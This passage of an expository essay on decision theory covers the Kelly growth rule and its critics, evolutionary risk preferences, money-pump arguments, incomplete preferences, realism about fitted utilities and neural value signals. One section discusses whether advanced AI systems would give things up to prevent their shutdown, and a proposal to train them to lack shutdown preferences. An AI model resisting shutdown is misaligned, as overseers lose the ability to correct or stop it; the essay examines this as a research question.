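which is highest when f is 20%. His wealth then grows by about 2% per bet. At 40% it slowly shrinks. The same method makes the bet of Peters and Gell-Mann attractive to an agent that can choose its stake. By risking a quarter of its wealth each time, it grows by about 0.6% per toss.

Kelly wrote that the gambler's reason for maximising the average logarithm has "nothing to do with the value function which he attached to his money". He imagined that the gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. The winnings then add up instead of multiplying, and the gambler should maximise the average payoff of each bet. So the same man, with the same feelings about money, would have a logarithmic fitted utility when he can reinvest and a linear one when he can't.

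Peters and Adamou (2018) generalise the contrast in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* by looking for a transformation of wealth whose average change over time equals its expected change in a single round. This transformation is wealth itself when gains add up and the logarithm of wealth when they multiply. An agent that maximises growth then maximises the expected value of the transformed wealth, which serves as a utility function. *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (Abramowitz, 2025) uses the same method to turn the money payoffs of a game into utilities for its players.

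### What the critics of the growth rule object to

Peters and Gell-Mann conclude that a theory of gambles needs only a description of how each gamble repeats, not utility. Economists have objected both to the rule itself and to what its advocates say about expected utility.

One objection to the growth rule is that it gives everyone the same answer. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the rule with expected utility theory on the choice between a safe asset and shares. The growth rule puts a fraction (μ − r)/σ² of the investor's wealth into shares, where μ is the expected return on shares, r is the safe return and σ is the volatility of shares. For a common family of utility functions, expected utility theory divides this fraction by γ, which measures the investor's aversion to risk. With returns of 7% and 2% and a volatility of 20%, the growth rule puts 125%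 of wealth into shares, which means borrowing to invest. An expected utility investor with γ = 2.5 would put in 50%. The theories agree only if γ = 1, which is logarithmic utility. This is a good reason to doubt that the growth rule describes most investors, but it is no reason to doubt that an agent could follow it.

Toda calls the programme pseudoscience because it has made so few testable predictions. He asks, for instance, what it would recommend to someone who earns, saves and consumes over three periods of life. The charge seems too strong, since he also points out that the rule for shares could be tested against what investors hold.

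Paul Samuelson (1971) objected to the claim that the growth rule is right for anyone who bets for long enough. In *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, he denied that the rule generally maximises, or even nearly maximises, the expected utility of final wealth. As Ross (1999) puts his argument, the rule's near-certain advantage is not enough to make other choices irrational. Someone who cares about average wealth can rationally make the 1.5 or 0.6 bet 100 times for the small chance of a fortune. Kelly had already conceded part of this, writing that if the betting stops after a fixed number of rounds, the best stake depends on how the gambler values ruin and great wealth.

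Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, defends the Kelly rule on practical grounds, because it gives the highest median wealth and reaches large goals soonest. He also lists its defects, including very large stakes when a short-term bet looks favourable.

The sharpest counterexample to the growth rule comes from Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*. Someone with 10,000 dollars faces three rounds of one of two processes. The first divides her wealth by 1,000 every round, leaving less than a cent. The second multiplies her wealth by 10 each round, but with a 1 in 10,000 chance of dividing it by a 1 followed by 200,000 zeros instead. The first has the higher growth rate, but the second has a more than 99.9% chance of leaving her with 10 million dollars. Nearly everyone would choose the second.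 The disaster would become likely over a great many rounds, so the example shows that the growth rule is a poor guide to short sequences. It is equally a counterexample to logarithmic utility, since an agent with that utility function would make the same choice as the growth rule.

Doctor and colleagues also rightly reject the claim that expected utility theory tacitly assumes repetition. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern single choices, and the proof involves no averaging over time or people. Peters and Gell-Mann say that their own methods give little insight into a gamble that happens only once.

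Meder, Rabe, Morville and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested whether people adjust their choices to the way their winnings accumulate. Gains and losses were added to the subjects' money in one part of the experiment and multiplied it in the other. The utility functions fitted to their choices were roughly linear in the first part and roughly logarithmic in the second, as the growth rule predicts.

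Doctor and colleagues, who discussed a preliminary version, give another explanation for the shift towards caution. Each treatment had 312 choices. The experimenters drew ten at random and paid out only the final result, within a range of 0 to about 560 dollars. Subjects could hardly work out how one choice would affect that result, especially when the amounts multiplied, and people tend to be more cautious when probabilities are unclear. Either explanation would account for a shift towards caution, but the growth rule predicted in advance a more specific shift, all the way from linear to logarithmic.

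### Inherited choices

Natural selection can also produce choices that fit a utility function in animals that calculate nothing. In the model that Robson (1996) developed in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, each type of animal inherits a gamble over resources, and the type whose numbers grow fastest takes over. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, restates the result. If a bundle of resources x leads to ψ(x) offspring on average, and type i obtains bundle xₖ with probability qₖ, its expected number of offspring is

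q₁ψ(x₁) + q₂ψ(x₂) + … + qₙψ(xₙ).

When the risks of different animals are independent, good and bad luck cancel out in a large population, and each type grows at this rate. Selection therefore favours the type that maximises expected utility, with ψ as its utility function.

The result changes when all members of a type share the same luck. Suppose each member leaves either 1.5 or 0.6 descendants, with equal probability. If each has its own draw, the type grows by 5% per generation. If a single draw, such as the weather, sets the number for all of them, the type shrinks by about 5% per generation in the long run, just as the bettor's wealth does. A rival type that always leaves one descendant would lose to this type in the first case and outlast it in the second. Each individual faces the same probabilities in both cases, so no utility function over its own number of descendants can account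 for the difference.

Robson's general formula covers both independent and shared risks. It averages the offspring of individuals within each possible environment, then averages the logarithms of these results over the environments. A type selected this way prefers an independent risk to a shared one with the same probabilities. It can even prefer a *dominated* gamble. Independent draws of 1.45 or 0.58 descendants are worse on either outcome than shared draws of 1.5 or 0.6, but the type with the independent draws grows by 1.5% per generation while the type with the shared draws shrinks.

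Selection may also favour animals that randomise. Robson describes an example by William Cooper and Robert Kaplan in which winters are snowy or clear with equal probability. Animals whose fur matches the ground leave 1.5 descendants, and the rest leave 0.6. All-white and all-dark types both shrink in the long run, but a type in which each animal's fur turns white with probability one half grows by 5% in either kind of winter. Preferring this randomisation to either fixed colour violates independence, as does the parent's preference for tossing a coin.

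Later models move the boundary between the choices that fit and those that don't.

- In *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* (Robatto and Szentes, 2017), births and deaths happen in continuous time. Shared changes in birth and death rates then lead to ordinary expected utility, but disasters that suddenly kill part of the population do not.
- *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving* (2020) adds luck that passes from parent to child. In the extreme case, where descendants inherit a draw of 1.5 in full, the lucky half grows by 50% per generation and soon makes up almost the whole type.
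- *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (2021) finds that the fastest-growing population is a mixed one, whose members differ in their aversion to shared risks and are all neutral towards independent ones.

These results are about models, in which a type can inherit any gamble without overhead. Robson gives a reason why real animals might carry something like a utility function. To hard-wire the best choice from every pair of N bundles, an animal would need N(N − 1)/2 separate responses, or 4,950 for 100 bundles. If it stored one value per bundle instead, it would need 100 values, plus some fixed overhead for comparing them.

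### Avoiding sure losses

The money pump is supposed to work on any agent, whatever its history. Suppose the traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam and Amsterdam to Cardiff holds a ticket to Amsterdam. She pays a dollar to swap it for Bangkok, another to swap Bangkok for Cardiff and a third to swap Cardiff for Amsterdam, which leaves her where she started but three dollars poorer. The pump stops if she drops any one of the three preferences, but the argument doesn't settle which. It therefore gives her a reason to choose as if she had some utility function, but not any particular one.

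A trader can exploit violations of independence in a similar way, but needs a random event between the swaps. Someone who adds up ranks, as in decision by sampling, takes 50 dollars over a 60% chance of 100 but prefers a 6% chance of 100 to a 10% chance of 50. Suppose he holds a ticket that pays 50 dollars if a ball drawn from an urn is red, which has a probability of 10%. For a cent, a trader offers to replace the prize with a 60% chance of 100 dollars. That makes the ticket a 6% chance of 100, so he accepts. If the ball isn't red, he has lost a cent. If it is red, he now holds a 60% chance of 100 dollars and pays another cent to swap it for a sure 50. Either way, he ends up with less than if he had kept his original ticket.

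A natural reply is that a sensible agent would see this coming. If the ticket-holder knows that he will swap back after a red ball, he should decline the first trade, and the traveller should decline to set out on a circle of swaps. But foresight can be turned against such agents too. Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz described a pump in 2020 that exploits it. In one version the traveller faces up to three decisions, and she knows the whole plan from the start:

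1. Take Cardiff and pay a dollar, or go on.
2. Take Bangkok, or go on.
3. Take Cardiff for nothing, or Amsterdam.

She reasons backwards from the last step, where she would take Amsterdam. At the second step she would therefore take Bangkok, which she prefers to Amsterdam. So at the first step she compares Cardiff, less a dollar, with Bangkok, and pays the dollar for Cardiff. She could have had Cardiff for nothing by going on twice. The ticket-holder can be exploited in the same way. If he foresees that he would swap back, he will pay a cent for a version of the 6% ticket that forbids the later swap, although he could have had the ordinary version free and not swapped.

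Edward McClennen defended a different reply in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A *resolute* agent adopts the plan it likes best at the start and carries it out. The resolute ticket-holder replaces his prize with the 60% chance and keeps that chance if the ball is red, even though he would take the sure 50 dollars if someone offered him that choice on its own. He pays no second fee and ends up with the lottery he wanted. His choices still violate independence, so an agent that can stick to a plan can avoid the loss without satisfying the axiom.

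Gustafsson, whose 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments* defends every axiom of expected utility theory in this way, rejects the reply. He holds that the rational choice at any point depends only on what the agent can still bring about, and not on the branches it has already passed. On this principle, the resolute ticket-holder is irrational when he refuses the sure 50 dollars, since he would accept it if he had arrived at the same choice by another route. But the principle closely resembles independence, which also requires the agent to ignore what would have happened had the ball been another colour. Someone who rejects independence has much the same reason to reject the principle, so the pump illustrates the conflict but doesn't settle it.

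### Incomplete preferences and the dispute about advanced AI

Completeness is the hardest axiom to defend with a money pump. The woman who can't rank 50 dollars against any chance between 65% and 80% of winning 100 dollars may swap a 76% chance for 50 dollars, and then swap the 50 dollars for a 75% chance, losing a percentage point for nothing. But she didn't prefer to make either swap, so the pump shows only that she could lose.

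She can also avoid the loss by never swapping into something worse than an option she has already turned down. Having given up the 76% chance, she refuses the 75% chance and keeps the 50 dollars. This policy also violates Gustafsson's principle, because it takes past options into account. But she loses nothing by following it, and she can still have no view about how 50 dollars compares with a 70% chance.

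This policy is central to a dispute about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *Coherent Decisions Imply Consistent Utilities* that an agent which never needlessly sacrifices what it wants must behave as if it had consistent utilities. He expects training and self-improvement to remove wasteful behaviour from very capable systems, so that they will look to humans like expected utility maximisers. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in a 2023 essay, *There Are No Coherence Theorems*. He pointed out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes the axioms as premises and does not mention losses. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore requires a further argument that violating the axioms leads to losses. That argument fails for completeness, because an agent that follows the simple policy can violate this axiom without loss.

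Thornley is right about the theorem. This matters in practice because he has proposed training AI systems to lack a preference between being shut down sooner and later, in the hope that they would then not give anything up to prevent shutdown. The proposal would fail if a system had to close every gap in its preferences to be competent.

There is some support for Yudkowsky's view, though, because the policy covers only successive swaps of a single holding. Suppose the woman makes two separate decisions, and a coin toss will determine which counts. She takes 50 dollars over a 76% chance of 100 dollars, and a 35% chance of 100 dollars over a 50% chance of 50 dollars. She can't rank the options in either pair, so both choices are open to her. The two utility functions that describe her preferences give 50 dollars a utility of 0.65 and 0.8.

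| | Expected utility if u(50) = 0.65 | Expected utility if u(50) = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The two lotteries she chose, one picked by the coin | 0.500 | 0.575 |
| The two she rejected, one picked by the coin | 0.543 | 0.580 |

By her own standards, she would have done better to reverse both choices. If she knows both questions in advance, she can avoid this by choosing a plan for the pair. If they arrive one by one, she has to let her earlier choices constrain later ones, even when they concern different lotteries. Ties aside, her whole record has to fit some utility function to rule out every such loss, whatever the questions and the odds that each one counts. The precedent rule would achieve this if she put her existing preferences on the list before she began. An agent that seldom faces such combinations has little to gain from it and could leave the gaps open.

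## Does the fitted utility function describe anything in the agent?

An agent that calculates with stored utilities, an agent bound by its past choices and a gambler who maximises the growth of his wealth can all make choices that fit a utility of 0.7 for 50 dollars. The first agent has that number in its memory. For the other two, the number seems to describe only their choices. Theorists disagree about which of these agents people resemble.

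On one view, a utility function only summarises preferences. The philosopher Patrick Maher called attributions of utility and probability a device for interpreting a person's preferences. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (Easwaran 2014) describes this as the standard interpretation of Savage's theory. The view's main attraction is that an observer can check every claim about utility against choices. Its defenders see nothing to disagree about between two theories of an agent's mind that predict the same choices in every situation.

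Others think of utility as a psychological quantity, such as strength of desire, that helps to cause choices. Bernoulli seems to have thought of it this way, and people ordinarily explain actions this way too, as when they say that someone bet on a team because she was confident it would win and she wanted the money. Desires also have effects other than choices. Someone who badly wants a job may be anxious before the interview and angry after a rejection.

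The philosopher Edward Elliott agrees that utilities and beliefs are real causes of choices, but argues in the draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* that very different numbers and formulas can represent the same utilities and beliefs. He compares them to length, which is the same real quantity whether we measure it in metres or inches.

Buchak points out that these positions answer two separate questions: whether preferences define utility or only reveal it, and whether utility corresponds to anything psychologically real. A *functionalist*, for example, holds that utility is a real mental state, but one defined partly by its role in producing preferences.

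### The billiard player

Von Neumann and Morgenstern claimed little about the mind. They wrote that they had practically defined utility as the quantity for which calculating expectations is legitimate. In 1948 Savage and the economist Milton Friedman defended expected utility theory with a comparison to billiards. We can predict an expert's shots by assuming he knows the equations of motion, judges the angles by eye and calculates instantly. Nobody believes he does all this, but if his shots didn't turn out roughly as the equations require, he wouldn't be an expert. Friedman and Savage held that we should likewise judge expected utility theory by its predictions, not by whether people say they calculate.

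This is a reasonable defence of the theory as a way of predicting choices, but it works better for billiards than for most choices under risk. Poor players lose matches, while nothing comparable removes people who buy insurance inconsistently. The defence also doesn't support any claim about how the player aims. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, note that we can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic even though it isn't one.

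They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, who maximises expected utility, is hit on the head and acquires the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, while his preferences stay the same. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger, but still chooses whatever keeps her safe. A theorem that starts from his preferences will assign him the same utilities as before, which no longer describe what he wants. Someone who thinks that preferences define utility will deny that this story is possible, but that denial is a further claim about minds that doesn't follow from the theorem.

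### Maurice and the die

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, gives a more precise version of the objection. It concerns theorems like Savage's, which use an agent's preferences to derive both its utilities and its *degrees of belief* (how confident it is that something is true).

Zynda's agent, Maurice (unrelated to Broome's nervous mountaineer), rates how believable things are on a scale from 1 to 10. His rating b is related to the usual probability p by

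b = 9p + 1.

An impossible event gets a rating of 1 and a certain event gets 10. Each face of a fair die has a probability of 1/6, so it gets 2.5. These ratings are not probabilities, even if they are all multiplied by the same number, because they don't add as probabilities do. "One or two" has a probability of 1/3 and gets 4, but the ratings of "one" and "two" add up to 5.

To value an option, Maurice multiplies the utility in each state by the state's rating and adds the products. He then subtracts the plain sum of the utilities. The result is

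Σbᵢuᵢ − Σuᵢ = Σ(9pᵢ + 1)uᵢ − Σuᵢ = 9Σpᵢuᵢ,

which is nine times the expected utility. Suppose he has utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1 for 0, 50 and 100 dollars.

| Option | Sum weighted by ratings | Plain sum | Maurice's value | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dollars on any of four faces | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0.667 |
| 50 dollars whatever happens | 10.5 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 0.700 |
| 100 dollars on any of five faces | 12.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 0.833 |

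Because of the subtraction, the result doesn't depend on how Maurice divides up the states. If he treats the four winning faces as a single event, its rating is 7, and the first option's weighted sum falls from 10 to 7. The plain sum also falls, from 4 to 1, so the value is still 6.

Multiplying numbers by nine doesn't change their order, so Maurice's preferences are exactly those of an expected utility maximiser. An observer who applies Savage's theorem to them will conclude that Maurice gives each face a degree of belief of 1/6. Zynda concludes that an agent can be represented as having probabilities for degrees of belief without having them.

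### Multiplying instead of adding

An observer can change the utilities in a similar way. Suppose an agent gives every outcome a positive score. To value a lottery, it raises each outcome's score to the power of that outcome's probability and multiplies the results:

s(x₁)^p₁ × s(x₂)^p₂ × … × s(xₙ)^pₙ.

This is the growth rule's formula with scores in place of wealth, so the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, with log s as its utility function.

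If the score is 10 raised to the power of the utility, the three prizes have scores of 1, 5.01 and 10. The running example then looks like this.

| Lottery | Product of scores | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of 100 dollars | 3.98 | 0.60 |
| Coin flip between 50 dollars and the 60% chance | 4.47 | 0.65 |
| 80% chance of 50 dollars with a 10% chance of 100 | 4.57 | 0.66 |
| 50 dollars for sure | 5.01 | 0.70 |
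| 75% chance of 100 dollars | 5.62 | 0.75 |

Elliott constructs a version that changes the degrees of belief instead. The agent's confidence in an event is 10 raised to the power of its probability, so each side of a fair coin gets 3.16. These confidences multiply to 10, whereas probabilities would add up to 1. The agent raises its confidence in each event to the power of the utility it would get in that event, then multiplies the results. Since (10^p)^u equals (10^u)^p, the products are the same as in the table.

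### Rival mechanisms or different notation

It isn't obvious that Maurice differs from an ordinary expected utility maximiser in any way that matters. Zynda describes several options for people who want to use the theorems to defend the view that rational degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. They can give up realism and treat degrees of belief as a way of describing preferences, so that there is no further fact about which numbers Maurice has. They can say that only comparisons, such as being more confident of an even number than of a six, are real, since ratings and probabilities agree on all of these. Or they can look outside the theorems for a reason, such as simplicity, to think the probabilities are the true description.

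Simplicity favours probabilities, because Maurice needs an extra subtraction. This gives an observer a good reason to write down probabilities, but it is weaker evidence about what goes on inside an agent, which may not use the simplest method.

Another reply, from the philosopher Alan Hájek in 2008, is that the laws of probability are part of the definition of a probability function, so Maurice's ratings violate them. Elliott answers that a degree of belief is a state of a person, not a function. The laws apply to the numbers we use to represent such states, and Hájek's reply works only if just one set of numbers can be correct. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* similarly suggests that the range from 0 to 1 is a convention, since it is unclear what it would mean to believe something to degree 7.

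Meacham and Weisberg object that if only comparisons of confidence are real, it seems nobody can be *much* more confident of one thing than another. You would decide almost at once whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but you would think longer about whether to stake it on Bush or Dick Cheney being one. The size of the difference in confidence helps to explain this. They also argue that we cannot use comparisons within one mind to establish that one person is more confident of something than another person.

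Orri Stefánsson, a philosopher who defended the comparative view in papers of 2017 and 2018, replies that comparisons can carry information about size. Suppose someone thinks that all six faces of a die are equally likely. "At most three" consists of three separate events, each as likely as a six, so we can say that she is three times as confident of it as of a six. If she is also more confident of rain than of rolling at most four, but less confident than of rolling at most five, her degree of belief in rain lies between 0.67 and 0.83. This seems a good answer for someone who makes many such comparisons, but it helps less with someone who makes only a few, because very different probabilities can agree with all of them.

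Elliott keeps more than comparisons but does not insist on one set of numbers. In his view, two theories express the same psychology if fixed rules can convert the beliefs and utilities in one into those in the other without changing which preferences go with them. One rule must convert each degree of belief by itself, and another must convert each utility by itself. It must also remain possible to combine any beliefs with any utilities.

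Maurice passes this test. We can convert each probability into a rating, keep the utilities unchanged and adjust the formula. The multiplying agent passes too. Elliott compares the adjustment to rewriting Hooke's law, by which the force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to the length of the stretch. If we used a scale on which the lengths of two rods laid end to end multiply instead of adding, the law would need a different equation, but the spring would be the same.

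Two explanations can fit the same choices even when no rule converts one into the other. Suppose a farmer values a ticket that pays 100 dollars in a wet summer exactly as much as one that pays 100 dollars in a dry summer. She may think both kinds of summer equally likely and value money the same in each. Or she may think a wet summer has a probability of 0.8, but care four times as much about money in a dry one. Since 0.8 × 1 equals 0.2 × 4, both explanations fit all her choices among such tickets. But no rule can convert the single utility of 100 dollars in the first explanation into the two utilities in the second. Elliott concludes that the explanations describe different psychologies.

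A third kind of agent distorts probabilities and then undoes the distortion. Its confidence in an event with a probability of 60% is only 0.36, but its attitude to risk turns 0.36 back into 0.6 before it weighs the outcomes. On the usual interpretation of rank-dependent utility, this agent differs from an ordinary expected utility maximiser, who has no such attitude. Elliott allows another interpretation, on which confidence and attitude to risk together make up a degree of belief in the expected utility sense, and the extra detail describes how the agent has that degree of belief.

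Elliott's test separates Maurice from the farmer, which their choices alone can't do, so it improves on asking which representations fit the same preferences. But it doesn't tell us what steps an agent takes. Elliott says that multiplying and then adding is just one way for beliefs, utilities and preferences to be related as the theory requires. A machine that stores 5.01 and takes powers runs a different program from one that stores 0.7 and multiplies, even if the numbers express the same utility. So two agents' beliefs and desires can differ only in notation while their decision procedures use different mechanisms.

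Elliott requires utilities to exist independently of preferences and to help cause them. Nothing in the stored table of answers does this, so the table has no utilities in his sense, even though a utility function fits all its answers. An agent that uses a benchmark is harder to classify, because its 0.7 may be a belief about the price of a ticket.

### Can the theorem define utility?

An observer who says that a fitted utility function explains a choice needs an account of what connects the function to the agent. Meacham and Weisberg argue that no representation theorem provides one, whether the theorist treats the connection as an empirical claim or as a definition.

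Many people will drive across town to save 10 dollars on a 50-dollar grocery bill, but not to save 10 dollars on a 2,295-dollar computer. Someone who claims that the fitted functions are people's actual utilities and degrees of belief can explain this by adding the joy of a bargain to the utilities. But if she does this for every impulse and bias, "utility" will include the things that we normally say get in the way of what people want.

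She might claim only that the functions are approximately right. Meacham and Weisberg reply that prospect theory and rank-dependent utility are better approximations. The budget experiments allow a milder verdict, since about half of the Berkeley students made choices that came close to fitting expected utility. But even a perfect fit would not settle whether the fitted function describes the students' desires.

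A more cautious claim is that the functions would describe people if people satisfied the axioms. We have no evidence for or against this claim, which Meacham and Weisberg compare to saying that perfect utilitarians would have no bodily desires.

If she instead defines utility as whatever function fits, nobody can refute her. But then people who violate the axioms have no utilities, and those who satisfy them maximise expected utility by definition, so advice to maximise it would be useless to both groups.

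A functionalist can answer part of this objection by fitting utilities to a person's behaviour as a whole. Buchak gives the example of someone who usually takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 50%, but once leaves it at home when rain is almost certain. We would still say that she finds carrying an umbrella only a moderate burden. One lapse doesn't show that she has no utilities, or that her utilities changed that morning. This reply works for occasional lapses, but not for the Allais choices, which many people make on reflection.

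We can also use the theorem to measure utilities that we have other reasons to believe in. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey assumed that people act on their beliefs and desires in roughly the way the theory describes, and worked out how to find both from their preferences. Suppose someone wants a prize, doesn't care how a coin lands, and is indifferent between winning the prize on heads and winning it on tails. Ramsey inferred that she is equally confident of heads and tails. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* distinguishes measuring beliefs and desires from justifying claims about rational belief and desire. We accept a thermometer's readings even though they rely on a prior theory of how mercury expands. But the measurement can be wrong if the assumption behind it is false. Ramsey's inference would give the wrong degrees of belief for the farmer who cares more about money in dry summers.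 *Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Probability* argues more generally that a theorem can yield a unique probability function without guaranteeing that the function measures the agent's confidence.

### What a utility of 0.7 explains

On the summary view, the fitted 0.7 can explain a choice only by placing it in a pattern. An observer who fitted the number to earlier choices can say that taking 50 dollars over a 64% chance of 100 is typical of this agent. That is informative in the same way as explaining a man's dinner order by saying that he always orders fish. On the causal view, the number refers to a state that produced both the earlier choices and this one, so it could also explain why there is a pattern. The observer then needs evidence that such a state exists.

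The views also differ on what utility differences mean. With utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1, the first 50 dollars adds 0.7 and the second adds 0.3. The multiplying agent makes the same choices with scores of 1, 5.01 and 10, where the first 50 dollars adds 4.01 and the second adds 4.99. The choices alone therefore don't show that an agent wants the first 50 dollars more than twice as much as the second.

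Elliott's approach removes the apparent conflict. Comparing differences on the utility scale corresponds to comparing ratios on the score scale, where the first 50 dollars multiplies the score by 5.01 and the second by only 2. Both comparisons give the same information, but anyone who compares differences has to say which scale she is using.

Even on a fixed scale, differences in fitted utility may reflect caution as well as desire. Suppose the scale runs from 0 for no money to 1 for 100 dollars, and a cautious agent wants the second 50 dollars as much as the first. Its strength of desire for 50 dollars is 0.5, but its caution raises this to 0.7 when it weighs risks. An agent that is indifferent to risk and whose strength of desire for 50 dollars is 0.7 would make the same choices. Someone who takes utility to summarise preferences has no reason to distinguish the two agents, but a realist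 does if desire and caution can vary independently, because the first agent's 0.7 then combines two psychological quantities. It would therefore be a mistake to read the fitted number as a measure of how happy the money would make the agent.

### Does the theorem give a reason to calculate?

Representation theorems show that anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility. If rational preferences satisfy the axioms, then rational people can be represented this way. Many writers have used the theorems to argue that rational people do maximise expected utility, and so that people ought to, but Meacham and Weisberg point out that this doesn't follow.

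They imagine a man called Jones who has a glass of whisky in front of him. By his own beliefs and desires, drinking it has the highest expected utility, but he pours it down the sink. If his choices as a whole fit the utility function of some puritan, he still satisfies the axioms. On the causal view, he has acted against his own desires. If utility only summarises preferences, there is no such conflict, because pouring the whisky away helps determine what his utilities are. Buchak notes that realists therefore need an extra principle, since someone can maximise the expectation of *some* utility function without maximising the expectation of her own.

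David Christensen tried to supply part of the missing connection by proposing that if you are more confident of one event than another, you ought to prefer to bet on the first for the same prize. He argued that this norm, together with the axioms, requires your degrees of belief to be probabilities. Meacham and Weisberg reply that any ratings that put events in the same order as the probabilities do will satisfy the norm. Maurice, for instance, satisfies it because he always prefers to bet on the event he finds more believable.

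A weaker conclusion is that people ought to choose as if they maximised expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this only repeats the demand to satisfy the axioms, which the argument assumed at the start. That seems to understate the theorem slightly, because someone could accept each axiom without noticing that together they let a single number settle every choice in the running example. Picking that number and calculating may also be less work for her than checking each new choice against all her old ones. But this is a reason of convenience, and the theorem doesn't determine which number she should pick. Jones could use the puritan's utilities, calculate correctly, and give up whisky as a result.

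Easwaran tries to justify expected utility in the opposite direction, by starting from utilities and probabilities and deriving what an agent ought to prefer. He rejects the familiar argument that maximising expected utility gives better results in the long run. A good series of choices can include bad ones, and no finite series makes a good result certain. We also can't prefer whatever series is very likely to turn out better, because that principle favours a near-certain small gain even when it comes with a tiny chance of catastrophe.

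His own starting point is dominance, the principle that an agent ought to prefer an option that is better in every state. He then adds principles about when an agent ought to be indifferent, and combines them with dominance. If an agent ought to prefer A to B, and ought to be indifferent between B and C, then it ought to prefer A to C.

The running example shows how such an argument can work. Represent a 60% chance of 100 dollars by 100 equally likely tickets, 60 with a utility of 1 and 40 with a utility of 0. Suppose that an agent ought not to mind if we move utility from one ticket to another. We can then spread the total evenly, so that every ticket has a utility of 0.6. A sure 50 dollars has a utility of 0.7 whichever ticket is drawn, which is always better than 0.6, so the agent ought to prefer it. Spreading the utility of a 75% chance of 100 dollars gives every ticket 0.75, so the agent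 ought to prefer that chance to the 50 dollars. This argument does not derive the utilities from preferences.

The argument depends mainly on the principle about moving utility between tickets, which someone who cares especially about the worst outcome will reject. The principle also works only on the right scale. If we moved the multiplying agent's scores in the same way, the 60% chance would come to 6.4 per ticket and wrongly rank above a sure 50 dollars, at 5.01. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem constructs a scale on which equal amounts balance. Easwaran can't use that construction, so anyone who argues as he does has to explain what about desires makes 0.7 the right measure.

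Easwaran presents his theory as a set of separable parts, without claiming to have refuted the standard approach. Adding a principle never reverses an earlier judgement, so someone persuaded by the Allais choices can drop the principle about moving utility and still keep what follows from dominance. The theory can also leave some options unranked, such as a life in the army and a life in the priesthood, whereas completeness would require the agent to compare them.

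## What evidence besides choices can show which procedure is at work?

Suppose an observer wants to know whether an agent calculates expected utilities or compares relative differences. Under both procedures, the agent chooses 50 dollars over a 60% chance of 100 and a 75% chance of 100 over 50 dollars. The procedures also agree on every other pair of gambles that offer one prize each, so no number of such choices would show which one the agent uses. The observer could instead offer other kinds of gambles, on which the procedures disagree, or she could record where the agent looks, how long it takes to choose or what happens in its brain.

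### Questions on which the procedures disagree

Each procedure matches expected utility only under certain conditions. The table compares four procedures with the calculator that stores utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1 for prizes of 0, 50 and 100 dollars.

| Procedure | Matches the calculator when | Question outside those conditions | Calculator takes | Procedure takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of 50 dollars (70%) or 100 dollars (30%) | The benchmark is independent of the options | Two options that each pay 100 dollars with probability 0.3 and otherwise 50. X pays 100 exactly when the benchmark is 100, Y only when it is 50 | Either | X |
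| Relative differences | There are two gambles with one prize each | 50 dollars, a 60% chance of 100 or a 75% chance of 100, all compared at once | 75% chance | 50 dollars |
| Growth rule, with 20 dollars to start | The agent reinvests its winnings, so gains multiply | 50 dollars or a 60% chance of 100, when the agent starts each round with 20 dollars and sets its winnings aside | 50 dollars | 60% chance |
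| Stored table of answers | Every probability is a multiple of 5% | 50 dollars or a 62.5% chance of 100 | 50 dollars | No entry |

An unexpected answer to one of these questions is evidence against only a particular version of a procedure. An agent that compares relative differences could take the three options two at a time and end up with the 75% chance. An agent that calculates expected utility could prefer X if it regards 100 dollars when tickets are expensive as a different outcome from 100 dollars when they are cheap. So the observer has to decide beforehand how each procedure would handle the new question. The agent might also change procedures when the question changes. Someone who works out the answer for a 62.5% chance may have looked up the answer for 60%.

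*The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) describes a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues. People learned which of two options won more often, and which of two other options lost less often. After each choice, they also saw what the other option would have given them. When they later chose between options from different pairs, they tended to prefer the better option from the losing pair to the worse option from the winning pair.

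That is a bad choice, but it makes sense if people had learned only a tendency to pick one option and avoid the other. Some learning algorithms learn only such tendencies. In an example by Hayden and Niv, an algorithm tries four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice and ends with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It makes the best choice every time, but its weights don't show that the second action is better than the first.

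Hayden and Niv conclude that learning values can't explain the result. This conclusion seems too strong, because people could have stored a value for each option measured against the average of its pair. The worse winning option would then have a negative value and the better losing option a positive one. The experiment is still evidence against values on a single scale that covers both pairs.

### Value signals in the monkey brain

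Neuroscientists have tried to observe the process directly by looking for neurons whose activity follows the value of an option. In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) recorded 931 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the brain just behind the eyes, while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices.

The experimenters used each monkey's choices to work out how much it liked one juice compared with the other. In one session, a unit of juice A was worth about 4.1 units of juice B. Every offer in that session could then be valued in units of B, so three units of B had a value of 3 and one unit of A had a value of 4.1. The experimenters then divided each trial into seven time windows and checked which quantities the neurons' activity followed in each.

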